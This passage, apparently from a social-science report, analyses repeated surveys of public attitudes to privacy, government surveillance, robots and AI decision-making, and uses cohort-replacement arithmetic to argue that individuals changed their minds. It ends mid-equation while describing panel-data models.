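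The researchers acknowledge several limits. Refusing to state one's income is only one kind of behaviour and may be a poor proxy for concern about privacy in general. Three-quarters of the rise remains unexplained, and changes in who was online or who answered pop-up surveys could account for some of it. This change in the sample seems the most serious problem. Enthusiasts made up a larger share of internet users in 2001 than in 2008, and if the people who joined later were more cautious by temperament, refusals would have risen without anyone becoming more private. The researchers also point to a bias in the other direction. Everyone in the data had agreed to answer a voluntary survey, so if the most guarded people increasingly declined, the true rise was larger than the measured one.

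### Wiretapping, cameras and online monitoring

People may want to keep their income private from a marketing company and still support police wiretapping of suspects. Interviewers for the General Social Survey, a US national survey that began in 1972, asked, "Everything considered, would you say that you approve or disapprove of wiretapping?" The Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Attitudes toward wiretapping* lists the answers for 14 years between 1974 and 1994. Approval was 16 percent in 1974, rose to 19 percent by 1978 and 23 percent by 1985, and peaked at 26 percent in 1989. It was still 23 percent in 1993, then dropped to 18 percent in 1994.

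Americans' approval of wiretapping rose by 10 points between 1974 and 1989, then lost most of that gain within five years. Cohort replacement might have contributed to the rise, but it continued after 1989, so it can't explain the fall. Approval may have been low in 1974 partly because of the Watergate scandal, which began when burglars were caught trying to bug the opposition's offices and led to President Nixon's resignation that year.

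The wording of the question affects answers more than the year does, so only answers to identical questions can show a trend. The Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, a short history of polling on surveillance, reports that 63 percent of Americans supported federal wiretapping in a 1974 Harris poll. That is 47 points higher than the General Social Survey's figure for the same year, and the gap is several times larger than any change the survey recorded over the next two decades. The General Social Survey's question does not mention who is listening or why, so a respondent might picture a political burglar, a jealous husband or a detective pursuing a kidnapper.

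The International Social Survey Programme allows such comparisons across countries as well as years, because research organisations in its member countries put the same questions to national samples. In the 2006 and 2016 surveys on the role of government, they asked whether the authorities should have the right to tap people's telephone conversations if the government suspected that a terrorist act was imminent. In 2016 they also asked about video surveillance of people in public areas and about monitoring e-mails and other information exchanged on the internet.

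| Power | Country | Earlier support | Later support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapping telephones when a terrorist act seems imminent | United States | 54% (2006) | 51% (2016) |
| Tapping telephones when a terrorist act seems imminent | Britain | 75% (2006) | over 75% (2016) |
| Video surveillance in public areas | United States | 65% (2016) | 63% (2024) |
| Monitoring e-mail and other online information | United States | 32% (2016) | 25% (2024, changed wording) |

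Support here means answering that the government definitely or probably should have the right. The American percentages are based on unweighted counts and leave out people who gave no opinion, so they may differ slightly from official estimates.

Americans' acceptance of telephone tapping fell by 3 points over the decade, according to the counts in the General Social Survey's *tapphone* record, a change that could be due to chance. In *Role of Government IV, ISSP, Britain, 2006*, a table from the social research archive ARK, 33 percent of British respondents said the authorities should definitely have the right to tap telephones, and 42 percent said they probably should. A decade later, The Independent reported that more than three-quarters of the British public would allow it. The difference between the two countries, more than 20 points, is much larger than the change within either. Americans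 and Britons of the same age had grown up with much the same telephones, so familiarity with the technology can't explain that difference.

Harding (2017), in *Key findings*, a summary of the British Social Attitudes survey, reports that 80 percent of people would allow video monitoring in public places and 50 percent would allow monitoring of e-mails and other online information. The interviews were finished before the 2017 attacks in Manchester and London, so these answers weren't a reaction to them. Harding also reports a quick change in opinion on another subject. The share of people who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relationships rose from 47 percent in 2012 to 64 percent in 2016, with every age cohort becoming more liberal.

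In the General Social Survey's *cctv* counts, support for video surveillance among Americans with an opinion changed little, from 65 percent in 2016 to 63 percent in 2024. But the share who answered "don't know" grew from about 1 percent to about 8 percent, and support among everyone asked fell from 63 to 58 percent. The survey changed its methods during the COVID-19 pandemic, and some people now answer online, where it may be easier to choose "don't know" than in front of an interviewer. The General Social Survey's *What is New About the 2024 GSS Release 3a* warns that apparent changes in 2021, 2022 and 2024 may come from the new methods rather than changes in opinion.

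Support for online monitoring seems to have fallen further. In the General Social Survey, it was 32 percent in 2016 (*emonitor*) and 25 percent in 2024 (*emonitor1*). The *emonitor1* question added social media content and described the information as personal, which makes the monitoring sound more intrusive. The wording, the survey method and a real change in opinion could each explain the drop. None of these American series shows acceptance rising as smartphones, doorbell cameras and social media became common.

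In the 2016 survey, older people across 19 European countries were more likely than younger people to grant their governments the right to tap telephones, use video surveillance and monitor the internet. This age pattern also differs from the one in Cato's camera poll. If the European pattern is a cohort effect, acceptance of these powers will slowly fall as younger cohorts replace older ones, but if it is an age effect, today's young Europeans will become more accepting as they get older.

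### After September 2001 and after Snowden

The attacks of September 2001 and Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 provide tests of how far events can change opinion. The National Academies' *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) includes a review of American polls after the attacks, which found that people had become less willing to give up their freedoms and more pessimistic about the protection of privacy. The review also found criticism of particular surveillance measures and recently revealed secret programmes.

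The review drew on the privacy scholar Alan Westin, who had identified five influences on how people balance security against civil liberties: the perceived threat of terrorism, how well the government seems to be dealing with it, how its programmes seem to affect civil liberties, people's earlier attitudes to security and civil liberties, and their broader political outlook. The first three can change within weeks. Experiences in youth might affect the last two, so on Westin's account a generation could hold different attitudes from its elders and still shift in the same direction when the threat grew or receded.

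Opinion also depended on whose calls the government was collecting. Mystery Pollster, a blog about polling methods, reports an NBC News/Wall Street Journal poll in which 51 percent approved and 46 percent disapproved of the Bush administration's wiretapping, without court orders, of calls between Americans and suspected terrorists abroad. Another of the blog's posts, *Gallup on NSA Phone Records* (2006), reports a Gallup question on which 43 percent approved and 51 percent disapproved of a database of billions of telephone numbers that Americans had dialled. Gallup reviewed many polls on the wiretaps while the controversy was new and found the country roughly divided, with a slight tilt towards approval, and less variation between differently worded questions than one might expect. The lower support for the database may therefore reflect a real distinction between listening to suspects and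 collecting everyone's phone records.

*The Privacy Generation*, a Pacific Standard article, cites a summer 2007 University of Connecticut poll in which more than 80 percent of respondents thought the government was likely to monitor ordinary Americans. Most opposed such monitoring but weren't particularly worried about it.

Snowden's documents brought the collection of telephone records back into the news in 2013. The polls that followed are hard to compare with earlier ones because pollsters described the programme differently. Gallup compared its own question with one from Pew and the Washington Post. Gallup asked about a government programme to compile telephone call logs and internet communications. Pew and the Post mentioned only telephone records, but told respondents that the government had obtained secret court orders and was tracking the calls of millions of Americans. The court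 orders may have reassured some respondents, and the secrecy and scale may have alarmed others.

Pew Research Center's *Americans feel the tensions between privacy and security concerns* (2016), a review of its own polls, reports that opposition to government surveillance increased after Snowden's disclosures. Yet Nextgov's *How Do Americans Weigh Privacy Versus National Security?* (2016) describes a poll in which the share of respondents who supported no surveillance measure fell from 42 percent in 2013 to 24 percent in 2016. The later poll came soon after terrorist attacks in Paris and in San Bernardino, California, which may explain the change, though the article does not test this.

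Cohort replacement is far too slow to produce a fall of 18 points in three years. In the simplified country, where adults are spread evenly across a 60-year age range, only one adult in 20 is replaced in three years. Even if everyone who died had opposed all surveillance and every new adult supported some, the share opposed to all surveillance would have fallen by only 5 points. Unless the two samples differed in some other way, most of the fall must have come from people changing their minds.

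Later polls don't show a single trend. AP-NORC's *Opposition to U.S. government surveillance grows* (2021) reports that in August 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, fewer than three in ten adults thought it acceptable for the government to analyse internet activity without a warrant to monitor threats. It found more support for cameras in public places. YouGov (2025) found that 42 percent of Americans would sacrifice personal privacy if it resulted in less crime and terrorism, up from 35 percent in March 2017. YouGov's *Privacy and Govt. Surveillance* (2025) gives a sample of 1,131 and a margin of error of 3.7 points for the 2025 poll, so the rise is only a little larger than sampling error could produce. YouGov's question also includes a benefit in exchange for the lost privacy, which AP-NORC's does not.

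Party loyalty can affect acceptance of surveillance as much as the threat does. In the same YouGov poll, 74 percent of Republicans and 10 percent of Democrats approved of President Trump's handling of government surveillance. Questions about a president's performance always divide the parties, but a gap that wide suggests that some people's tolerance of surveillance depends on who is conducting it, and so can change quickly after an election.

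### Who refused the census in 1940

The American census of 1940, the first to ask people what they earned in wages, offers a check on two beliefs about earlier generations. People who expect tolerance to grow usually assume that those generations guarded their privacy more closely, while others imagine that they simply did as the authorities told them. Cullen and Nicholas (2026), in *Demand for Privacy from the U.S. Government*, examined the records of 24.9 million wage earners aged 25 to 65 and found that about 5.1 percent, or 1.2 million people, withheld their income.

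The income question had caused a political fight. Charles Tobey, a Republican senator, introduced a resolution to delete it, and the Chicago Tribune reported on "Census Snooping". The Census Bureau responded by letting people write down their income and hand it to the census taker in a sealed envelope, but people used only about 200,000 of the 15 million forms it had printed for this. Anyone who refused to answer risked a fine of up to $100 and 60 days in prison, although the Bureau did not enforce the penalty.

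Cullen and Nicholas count both blank entries and zeros as refusals. They compared 100 blank entries with the original handwritten forms and found no income on 95 percent of the forms. The zeros are harder to interpret, since someone who was unemployed throughout 1939 and found a job in early 1940 could truthfully have reported no wages for the year. Among people who had worked at least 40 hours a week for all 52 weeks, the refusal rate was 3.7 percent, which may be closer to the true rate.

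Most people gave their wage income, at a time when trust in the government was unusually high, but more than a million apparently broke the law by withholding it. Average refusal rates ranged from 5.2 percent in Massachusetts to 11.8 percent in South Dakota. People whose occupation, home and education suggested a very high or very low income were nearly twice as likely to refuse as those in between. Among the country's largest taxpayers, about a fifth of those who were of working age and had jobs gave no wage income.

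The census takers usually lived near the people they interviewed. People were more likely to refuse the more their home's value differed from the census taker's, in either direction. Refusals had little to do with a county's support for the Republicans, whose politicians had led the opposition to the question. Cullen and Nicholas conclude that people were mainly worried about standing out in their community, rather than defending privacy as a principle. Much as in Goldfarb and Tucker's surveys, people's willingness to reveal their income depended on the situation.

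The 5 percent rate from 1940 and the 13 percent rate from 2001 to 2008 do not show whether Americans became more private, because they were collected under different conditions. In 1940, a government employee questioned people in their homes, and refusing to answer was against the law. The later rate counts people who declined one question in a voluntary online survey.

The census contains evidence that experience can have a lasting effect. Under a short-lived law of 1924, newspapers in some places published taxpayers' names and the amounts they had paid. Sixteen years later, people aged 40 to 65 were more likely to refuse to tell the census their income if they lived in a county where this had happened. The increase was 0.3 percentage points, or about 6 percent of the average refusal rate. In the counties where the newspapers had the highest circulation, it was about a quarter of the average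 rate. Among people under 40, the lists made almost no difference.

Comparing counties avoids the identification problem. Two 50-year-olds from different counties in the 1940 census had the same birth year and survey year, so age, birth year and survey year cannot explain a difference between them. If their counties were otherwise alike, the difference could be due to the published lists. Cullen and Nicholas found few important differences between the counties, although those with the lists had received more federal relief money.

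The people who reacted were between 24 and 49 when the lists appeared, which doesn't fit the idea that events shape people mainly in their late teens and early twenties. Pacific Standard applies that idea to surveillance. Those who were 18 to 23 at the time showed little sign of a reaction, perhaps because few of them read the lists or had incomes worth hiding. How much people stood to lose from the exposure seems to have mattered more than how young they were.

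Some people with more at stake were less likely to withhold information. Cullen and Nicholas found that Japanese residents were less likely to withhold their income if they had a higher predicted risk of wartime internment. After a decade of mass deportations, Mexican residents were also less likely to withhold theirs in places with more police. The researchers attribute this to pressure to comply. During the Second World War, the Census Bureau supplied data that helped the military find and incarcerate Japanese Americans.

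## Repeated surveys on robots, AI and automated decisions

Pollsters began asking about robots and AI decades after they began asking about wiretaps, so these series are short. But they cover years when many people first used the technologies, which makes them useful for seeing whether acceptance rises with exposure.

Gnambs and Appel (2019), in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, analysed answers from 80,396 people in 27 European Union countries. The data came from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, which draws a fresh sample each time. Interviewers visited people in March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017, and described a robot as a machine that can help with everyday tasks without constant guidance, such as a factory co-worker, a robot cleaner or a search-and-rescue robot. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 (most negative) to 9 (most positive).

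| Attitude | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General view of robots | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Having a robot assist you at work | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Having a robot perform a medical operation on you | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Robots providing services and company to elderly or infirm people | – | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | – | 2.7 | 2.9 |

To compare the changes, Gnambs and Appel divided them by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. Over the five years, the general view of robots fell by 0.21 standard deviations and comfort with robots at work fell by 0.30. If the answers followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.30 would mean that a random person from 2017 had a 58 percent chance of being less comfortable than a random person from 2012. By comparison, campaigns designed to change attitudes shift them by about 0.22 standard deviations on average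 and rarely by more than 0.33.

Comfort with robotic surgery rose by 0.09 standard deviations, and comfort with driverless cars also rose slightly. Comfort fell most steeply for the use that people had liked most, and nearly all of that fall came after 2014.

Age made almost no difference to people's general view of robots once the researchers had adjusted for gender, education and employment. A ten-year age difference changed the rating by less than 1 percent. Older people were slightly less comfortable with robots at work, in care and in cars, and slightly more comfortable with robotic surgery.

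However, adjusting for education could hide a difference between generations. Older Europeans had spent fewer years in education, and people with more education liked robots better. If each cohort is better educated than the last, cohort replacement could make the public friendlier to robots, but an age estimate that holds education constant would not show this.

Cohort replacement can't have caused the fall in comfort with robots at work. In the simplified country from earlier, new adults replace one twelfth of the population in five years. To lower the average by 0.9 points on their own, those new adults would have to score about 11 points lower than the people who died, on a scale only 9 points long. Most of the fall must have come from individuals becoming less comfortable.

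The fall was also steep in some countries where people had been especially keen on robots. The general view of robots fell by 0.41 standard deviations in Sweden and 0.28 in Denmark, but hardly changed in Italy or Portugal. People in countries with more residents over 65 viewed robots more favourably, although older individuals did not. Gnambs and Appel suggest that ageing societies need help with care, which would affect the opinions of both young and old.

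To explain the decline, Gnambs and Appel draw on a psychological theory about things that both attract and repel. According to the theory, people think mainly of a technology's benefits while it is remote and give more weight to its drawbacks as it gets closer. News stories about robots taking jobs may also have contributed to the decline. Gnambs and Appel also expect people to warm to robots after using them. The surveys don't test any of these explanations.

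### European opinion after 2017

The decline in Europeans' positive views of robots seems to have stopped after 2017. The share with a positive view fell from 70 percent in 2012 to 64 percent in 2014, according to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) reports 62 percent for April and May 2024, one point higher than in 2017. The 2024 figure is only loosely comparable with the earlier ones because the question was about robots and AI in the workplace, its wording had changed since 2017, and the United Kingdom had left the EU.

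The share of Europeans who thought robots and AI were good for society fell from 68 percent in 2017 to 63 percent in 2024. But the share who expected them to destroy more jobs than they created also fell, from 74 to 66 percent.

People can view AI favourably without accepting surveillance or AI autonomy. Danes were the most positive in the EU about robots and AI at work, at 86 percent, but only 19 percent of them were positive about using digital technologies to monitor workers, and 2 percent about using them to fire workers automatically. Across the EU, 67 percent were positive about using such technologies to improve workers' safety, 31 percent about monitoring and 16 percent about automatic firing.

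Even the survey's sponsor, the Commission, blurred this distinction. Its press release, *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), said that "a majority supports using robots and AI to make decisions at work". The closest result in the survey is that 53 percent agreed that robots and AI *can* be used to make accurate decisions there, which is a judgement about performance, or trust. On whether to permit such decisions, 74 percent said it would be important to prohibit fully automated decision-making.

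### Seven decisions and four levels of human control

A Swiss study measured acceptance of AI autonomy more directly, by asking who should make particular decisions. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and a separate sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022. By the second survey, 96 percent of respondents had heard of it and 45 percent had tried it.

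Respondents considered seven decisions:

- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting the premium for liability insurance
- granting a loan
- diagnosing a patient
- choosing a job applicant to interview
- ending a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

Respondents rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions. They then chose which of four levels of human control would be best for each decision. The table gives the average percentage across the seven decisions.

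| Who should decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system, independently | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| An AI system, with a human always checking and intervening if necessary | 30.0 | 26.1 |
| A human, with advice from an AI system | 42.1 | 40.6 |
| A human, without AI | 18.0 | 25.5 |
| Don't know | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Support for excluding AI rose by more than 7 percentage points, and a drop in support for letting AI decide under supervision accounted for more than half of that rise. Nearly three-quarters of the answers in 2023 were still in favor of some role for AI, but only a third were in favor of letting it make the decision, with or without a human check.

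Answers on acceptability changed similarly. Overall opposition grew from 47 to 52 percent and became stronger. The share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9 to 30.1 percent, while the share answering "rather unacceptable" fell from 23.4 to 22.0 percent.

In both surveys, people were least willing to accept AI in decisions about releasing prisoners, ending therapy and hiring, and more willing to accept it in those about fake news and insurance premiums. Only about 3 percent would let AI decide without human oversight whether to end a patient's therapy. But demand for human control also grew in less sensitive areas, rising on a four-point scale from 2.33 to 2.58 for insurance premiums and from 2.55 to 2.81 for loans.

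Acceptance fell by a statistically significant amount for four of the seven decisions according to the caption of the paper's main chart, but for five according to the text. The tables don't show which count is right, because they report tests of changes in the answers to all seven decisions combined. Demand for human control rose significantly for five of the seven.

Baumann and colleagues report age differences only for the seven decisions combined. In 2022, people aged 40 to 64 rated AI 0.23 points lower than people under 40 on the five-point acceptability scale. By 2023 the difference was 0.05 points, too small to distinguish from chance. People aged 65 and over did not differ significantly from the under-40s in either year. The gap between the under-40s and the middle group shrank by 0.18 points, with a standard error of about 0.12, so the change could be due to chance. If it was real,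 it might mean that acceptance fell more among the under-40s than among people aged 40 to 64, since overall acceptance fell.

Language and education mattered more. The share who wanted only humans to decide about ending therapy rose from 30 to 56 percent among French speakers, but only from 28 to 32 percent among German speakers. Baumann and colleagues suspect this is because the media in the two regions covered AI differently. Among people with a general education, the share who wanted only humans to make medical diagnoses rose from 18 to 31 percent, while university graduates' acceptance of AI diagnosis hardly changed.

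As with the robot ratings, cohort replacement is too slow to explain these shifts, since it would replace only 2.5 percent of the simplified country's adults in 18 months. Many people must have changed their minds. The release of ChatGPT and the growing news coverage of AI are plausible reasons, but the study can't separate their effects from those of other events in Switzerland over the same period.

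### American opinion by age

Pew has asked Americans its question about concern and excitement over AI since 2021. McClain and Park give the percentage who were more concerned, by age:

| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 37 |
| December 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 38 |
| July–August 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 52 |
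| August 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 51 |
| June 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 50 |
| June 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 52 |

Between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, which looks like a large period effect. Young adults were still much less concerned than older adults.

From 2024 to 2026, concern rose by 16 points among adults under 30 and by 4 points among those aged 30 to 49. It fell by 9 points among those aged 50 to 64 and was unchanged among the over-65s. The figure for all adults was 52 percent in both 2023 and 2026, so the national average does not show these changes.

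The share of people who were more excited than concerned fell in every age group between 2021 and 2026. It dropped from 25 to 11 percent among under-30s and from 11 to 4 percent among those 65 and over.

Among adults under 30, concern also rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026. As with refusals to state one's income, young people had become less accepting than their predecessors were at that age, although people can be concerned about a technology without judging it impermissible.

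### Did the young change, or did different people become young?

Between the 2024 and 2026 surveys, about two of the under-30 group's twelve birth years turned 30 and left, and two new ones turned 18 and joined. Simple arithmetic shows whether this turnover could have raised concern from 39 to 55 percent. Let

change = r × (n − l) + (1 − r) × d

where r is the share of the group that turned over, n is the percentage of newcomers who were concerned in 2026, l is the percentage of leavers who were concerned in 2024, and d is the average change among the people who stayed.

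The change was 16 points, and r is about one sixth. Suppose that opinion among those who stayed did not change (d = 0), and that the leavers had been as concerned as the rest of the group (l = 39). Then

n = 39 + 16 × 6 = 135.

For newcomers alone to explain the rise in concern, 135 percent of them would have to be concerned, which is impossible, so people who were already in the group must have become more concerned.

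The calculation assumes that each year of age makes up an equal share of the group. It also rounds up the turnover, since the surveys were only 22 months apart. Using the exact interval would make the required percentage even higher.

The assumption about the leavers matters more. If they had been much less concerned than the rest, the people who stayed would have started above 39 percent, and less of the rise would have to come from newcomers. But to account for the rise, the share who were concerned would still have to be 96 points higher among newcomers than among leavers. Nearly all 18- and 19-year-olds would have to be concerned in 2026, and almost no 28- and 29-year-olds could have been concerned in 2024. That isn't credible, since 47 percent of people aged 30 to 49 were concerned in 2024.

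Sampling error weakens the result somewhat. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for all 3,488 respondents, but the margin for a single age group is larger. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reports that the 2024 survey had 5,410 respondents. If only a tenth of the respondents were under 30, the figures for that group could be off by nearly 6 points in 2026 and 5 points in 2024. The rise could then plausibly have been between about 9 and 23 points.

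At the bottom of that range, turnover alone could explain the rise only if 93 percent of newcomers were concerned, and no age group in any of the six surveys exceeded 61 percent. The 2025 figure of 47 percent lies halfway between the other two, which makes it less likely that the rise came from one odd sample.

A change in who answers Pew's surveys could also look like a change of opinion. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 86 percent of invited panel members took part in 2026, but the response rate was 3 percent after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Weighting can correct for the age and education of the people who are missing, but not necessarily for their opinions about AI. This would explain the rise only if young people who worry about AI had become much more willing to answer between 2024 and 2026. Pew also added some telephone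 interviews to its online surveys in 2024, but apparently before the August survey, so they are unlikely to explain the rise.

Turnover could still have made a moderate contribution. If 75 percent of the newcomers were concerned, turnover would account for 6 of the 16 points, and concern among those who stayed would have risen by a net 12 points.

The same test gives an equally impossible answer for the 50-to-64 group, where concern fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026. About three of its fifteen birth years turned over. If turnover had caused the whole fall, the percentage of newcomers who were concerned would have to be

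59 − 12 × 5 = −1.

Many people in their fifties and early sixties must have become less concerned during the same years that many people in their twenties became more concerned. Cohort replacement is too slow to explain either change.

The rise in concern among the young could be the beginning of a lasting cohort effect or a temporary reaction to a stage of life, such as looking for a first job. Pew would have to find out whether the under-30s of 2026 are still unusually concerned in their thirties and forties to tell which.

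Worry about jobs is a plausible cause. McClain and Park report that 73 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61 percent in 2024. But the share also rose among people aged 50 to 64, from 69 to 72 percent, while their overall concern fell. Expecting job losses therefore doesn't always make people more concerned about AI, though it may matter more to people with most of their working lives ahead of them.

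### The heaviest users expect the most harm

Young Americans became more concerned about AI even as they used it. In *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) analysed a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults. Adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots and the most likely to expect AI to do harm.

| Percentage who | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
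|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI chatbots | 66 | 61 | 42 | 23 |
| Expect AI to affect society negatively over 20 years | 48 | 39 | 38 | 35 |
| Expect AI to affect society positively over 20 years | 14 | 17 | 18 | 15 |
| Expect AI to affect them personally in a negative way | 37 | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| Are not sure how it will affect society | 8 | 12 | 12 | 21 |

Older people were more often unsure, which lowers their share of negative answers but only partly explains the difference between age groups. Among the under-30s, negative expectations for society exceeded positive ones by 34 points, compared with 20 to 22 points in the other age groups.

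Chatbot use had grown in every age group since 2024, when Pew found that 55 percent of under-30s and 12 percent of over-65s used chatbots. The 2024 question was slightly different, so the growth is approximate. Over roughly the same period, concern rose among under-30s but fell among people aged 50 to 64, whose chatbot use went from 25 to 42 percent.

Young people also had doubts about their own use of chatbots. Among adults under 30, 25 percent thought chatbots helped their creativity and 20 percent thought chatbots hurt it. Among people over 65, the figures were 10 and 2 percent. Young people differ from older ones in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that using a chatbot makes anyone pessimistic. Studies that follow the same users over time can test that better.

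*Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports on an American survey of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 for the news site Axios, taken a month after Pew's June survey. In it, 71 percent said they were at least as comfortable with AI as a year earlier. This need not contradict Pew, because the figure includes people who had been uneasy about AI and were still just as uneasy. As many as 29 percent had become less comfortable, and 27 percent believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. People can also grow more comfortable with a chatbot while worrying more about AI's effect on the job market.

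The two polls measure different kinds of acceptance. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) describes a distinction from earlier research between using AI oneself, being willing to let it make decisions, and judging it desirable for society. Chatbot use belongs to the first kind, the Swiss question about who should decide belongs to the second, and Pew's questions about concern and harm are closer to the third.

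### Young people outside the United States

Young Europeans viewed AI more favourably than their elders in the European Commission's 2024 survey. Among those aged 15 to 24, 74 percent took a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace, compared with 54 percent of people 55 and over. The gap was similar for using digital technologies to allocate tasks or manage working hours, which 62 percent of the youngest group and 40 percent of the oldest viewed positively. Yet young Europeans were also slightly more likely to think that robots and AI required careful management, by 87 to 83 percent.

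Young Americans were also less concerned than their elders in 2024 (39 percent compared with 59 percent), and most of the rise in their concern came later. The European survey can't show whether young Europeans have since become more concerned too, so this result doesn't show that Europe differs from the United States.

In European surveys from 2026, many people use AI and most want its development carefully regulated. About 40 percent of people in a Eurobarometer survey from February and March used generative AI at least weekly, according to HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* reports that 80 percent of Europeans wanted careful regulation of AI development even if it constrained developers, while 15 percent wanted as few restrictions as possible. Social Europe's *Europeans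 are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey in which 41 to 45 percent of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or answered "don't know".

Flanders and Nungsari examined a wider range of countries, using provisional data from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs. The data covered 40,960 respondents in 24 countries who said whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Flanders and Nungsari sorted them into eleven groups by their other values, and between 49 and 62 percent of each group viewed AI favourably. Optimism about science and technology in general was the strongest predictor of a favourable view in the pooled data, and one of the leading predictors in every country.

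Those levels are far higher than the 9 percent of Americans who told Pew in 2026 that they were more excited than concerned, but the questions differ. Pew asked about feelings rather than whether AI will benefit humanity, and it let people say they were equally excited and concerned, as 37 percent did. Someone who thinks AI will benefit humanity may still be more concerned than excited about its spread into daily life. The World Values Survey figures also come from a single round, so they can't show a trend.

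### The changing meaning of "AI"

The words in a survey question can come to describe different things even when the question stays the same. In 2021, Pew told respondents that AI computer programs were designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". It then asked how they felt about the increased use of such programs in daily life. From December 2022, it dropped the explanation and asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)".

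The new wording doesn't seem to have made much difference to the level of concern, which was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It can't explain the jump to 52 percent in 2023, because Pew used it in both 2022 and 2023. But respondents' idea of AI had probably changed. The 2022 survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, before most people had tried a chatbot. By February 2026, half of American adults used one. The European Commission's definition of AI for its 2024 survey named ChatGPT as the best-known example of AI that creates new content.

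Rising concern can therefore mean that people have become less tolerant of the same systems, or that they are judging more powerful systems by the same standard. Concern can even rise while people become more tolerant. Suppose people become concerned when they think AI has exceeded the level of autonomy they accept, on a scale from 0 to 10. In 2021, a typical person accepts AI up to level 4 and thinks it has reached level 3. By 2026, the same person accepts AI up to level 6 but thinks it has reached level 8. This person has become concerned despite accepting more autonomy than before.

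Pew's question measures only whether AI has passed a person's limit, so it can't distinguish growing tolerance of this kind from a loss of tolerance. It also can't show what happened among the 50-to-64-year-olds, who may have raised their limits or may have tried a chatbot and decided that AI was less powerful than they had feared.

The problem also affects comparisons between age groups. In the February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 66 percent of adults under 30 had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 20 percent of those 65 and over. A 22-year-old might answer Pew's question thinking of software that screens job applications, while a 75-year-old might think of a voice assistant or a robot from a film. Some of the gap between their answers would then reflect different ideas of what AI is rather than different attitudes toward it.

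Questions about robots have the same weakness. Gnambs and Appel note that people tend to imagine robots as human-like, although most robots in use are not. Interviewers in 2012 mentioned robot cleaners and rescue machines, while those in 2024 mentioned surgical robots and automatic supermarket tills.

Describing the decision and the level of human control in a survey question reduces the problem. For example, the statement "A human should always check the decision" means much the same whichever program decides to grant a loan. Baumann and colleagues also gave both of their samples the same definition of AI, with examples such as self-driving cars and facial recognition, and told them to ignore superhuman machines from science fiction. Acceptance still fell, which makes it harder to attribute the Swiss result to a change in vocabulary.

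But people probably can't set aside what they have learned about AI since the last survey. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have pictured more autonomous systems despite the definition, and that part of the shift may reflect a changed idea of what AI is. Someone who has seen a chatbot invent a fact may trust a loan program less, even if the program hasn't changed. Researchers could check for this in a particular use, such as lending, by asking respondents how often they think the system makes mistakes and whether they would accept its decisions if it made fewer than a human. If acceptance fell only among people who had come to expect more mistakes, the change would reflect lower trust, and better systems might reverse it.

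## Studies that question or observe the same people again

In *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025) surveyed the same 5,899 people in Denmark in 2022 and 2024. The number who thought the benefits of AI in health care outweighed the risks fell from 2,384 to 2,044, a drop of about 6 percentage points. Of those who saw net benefits in 2022, 999 no longer did in 2024, while 659 other people had come to that view. A survey with a fresh sample each time would have shown the overall drop, but could not have shown that more than 1,600 people had changed their answer.

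It is harder to know whether those people changed their minds for good. Someone whose answer was no longer favourable in 2024 may have turned against medical AI, or may have read an alarming article that morning and returned to their usual opinion a week later. Cohort replacement depends on most adults keeping their views, whereas a quick and lasting change in tolerance requires many adults to change theirs permanently.

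### Telling lasting changes from passing ones

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two models of how people answer the same question over the years. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a baseline, and events move their answers away from it only temporarily. In the active updating model, each change becomes the starting point for the next answer. If y(t) is a person's answer in survey t, U is their baseline, and v(t) is whatever else influences the answer at the time, then

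settled dispositions: y(t) = U + v(t)

active updating: y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t)

Suppose someone rates their acceptance of cameras at work as 2 out of 10 in one survey and 6 in the next. If people actively update their attitudes, the best forecast for a third survey is 6, and the first answer doesn't improve it. If people have settled dispositions, the best forecast is 4, the average of the two answers, because both are equally good evidence of the person's baseline.

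Two surveys can't distinguish the models, but three can. Kiley and Vaisey estimated

y(3) = α + β × [φ × y(2) + (1 − φ) × y(1)]

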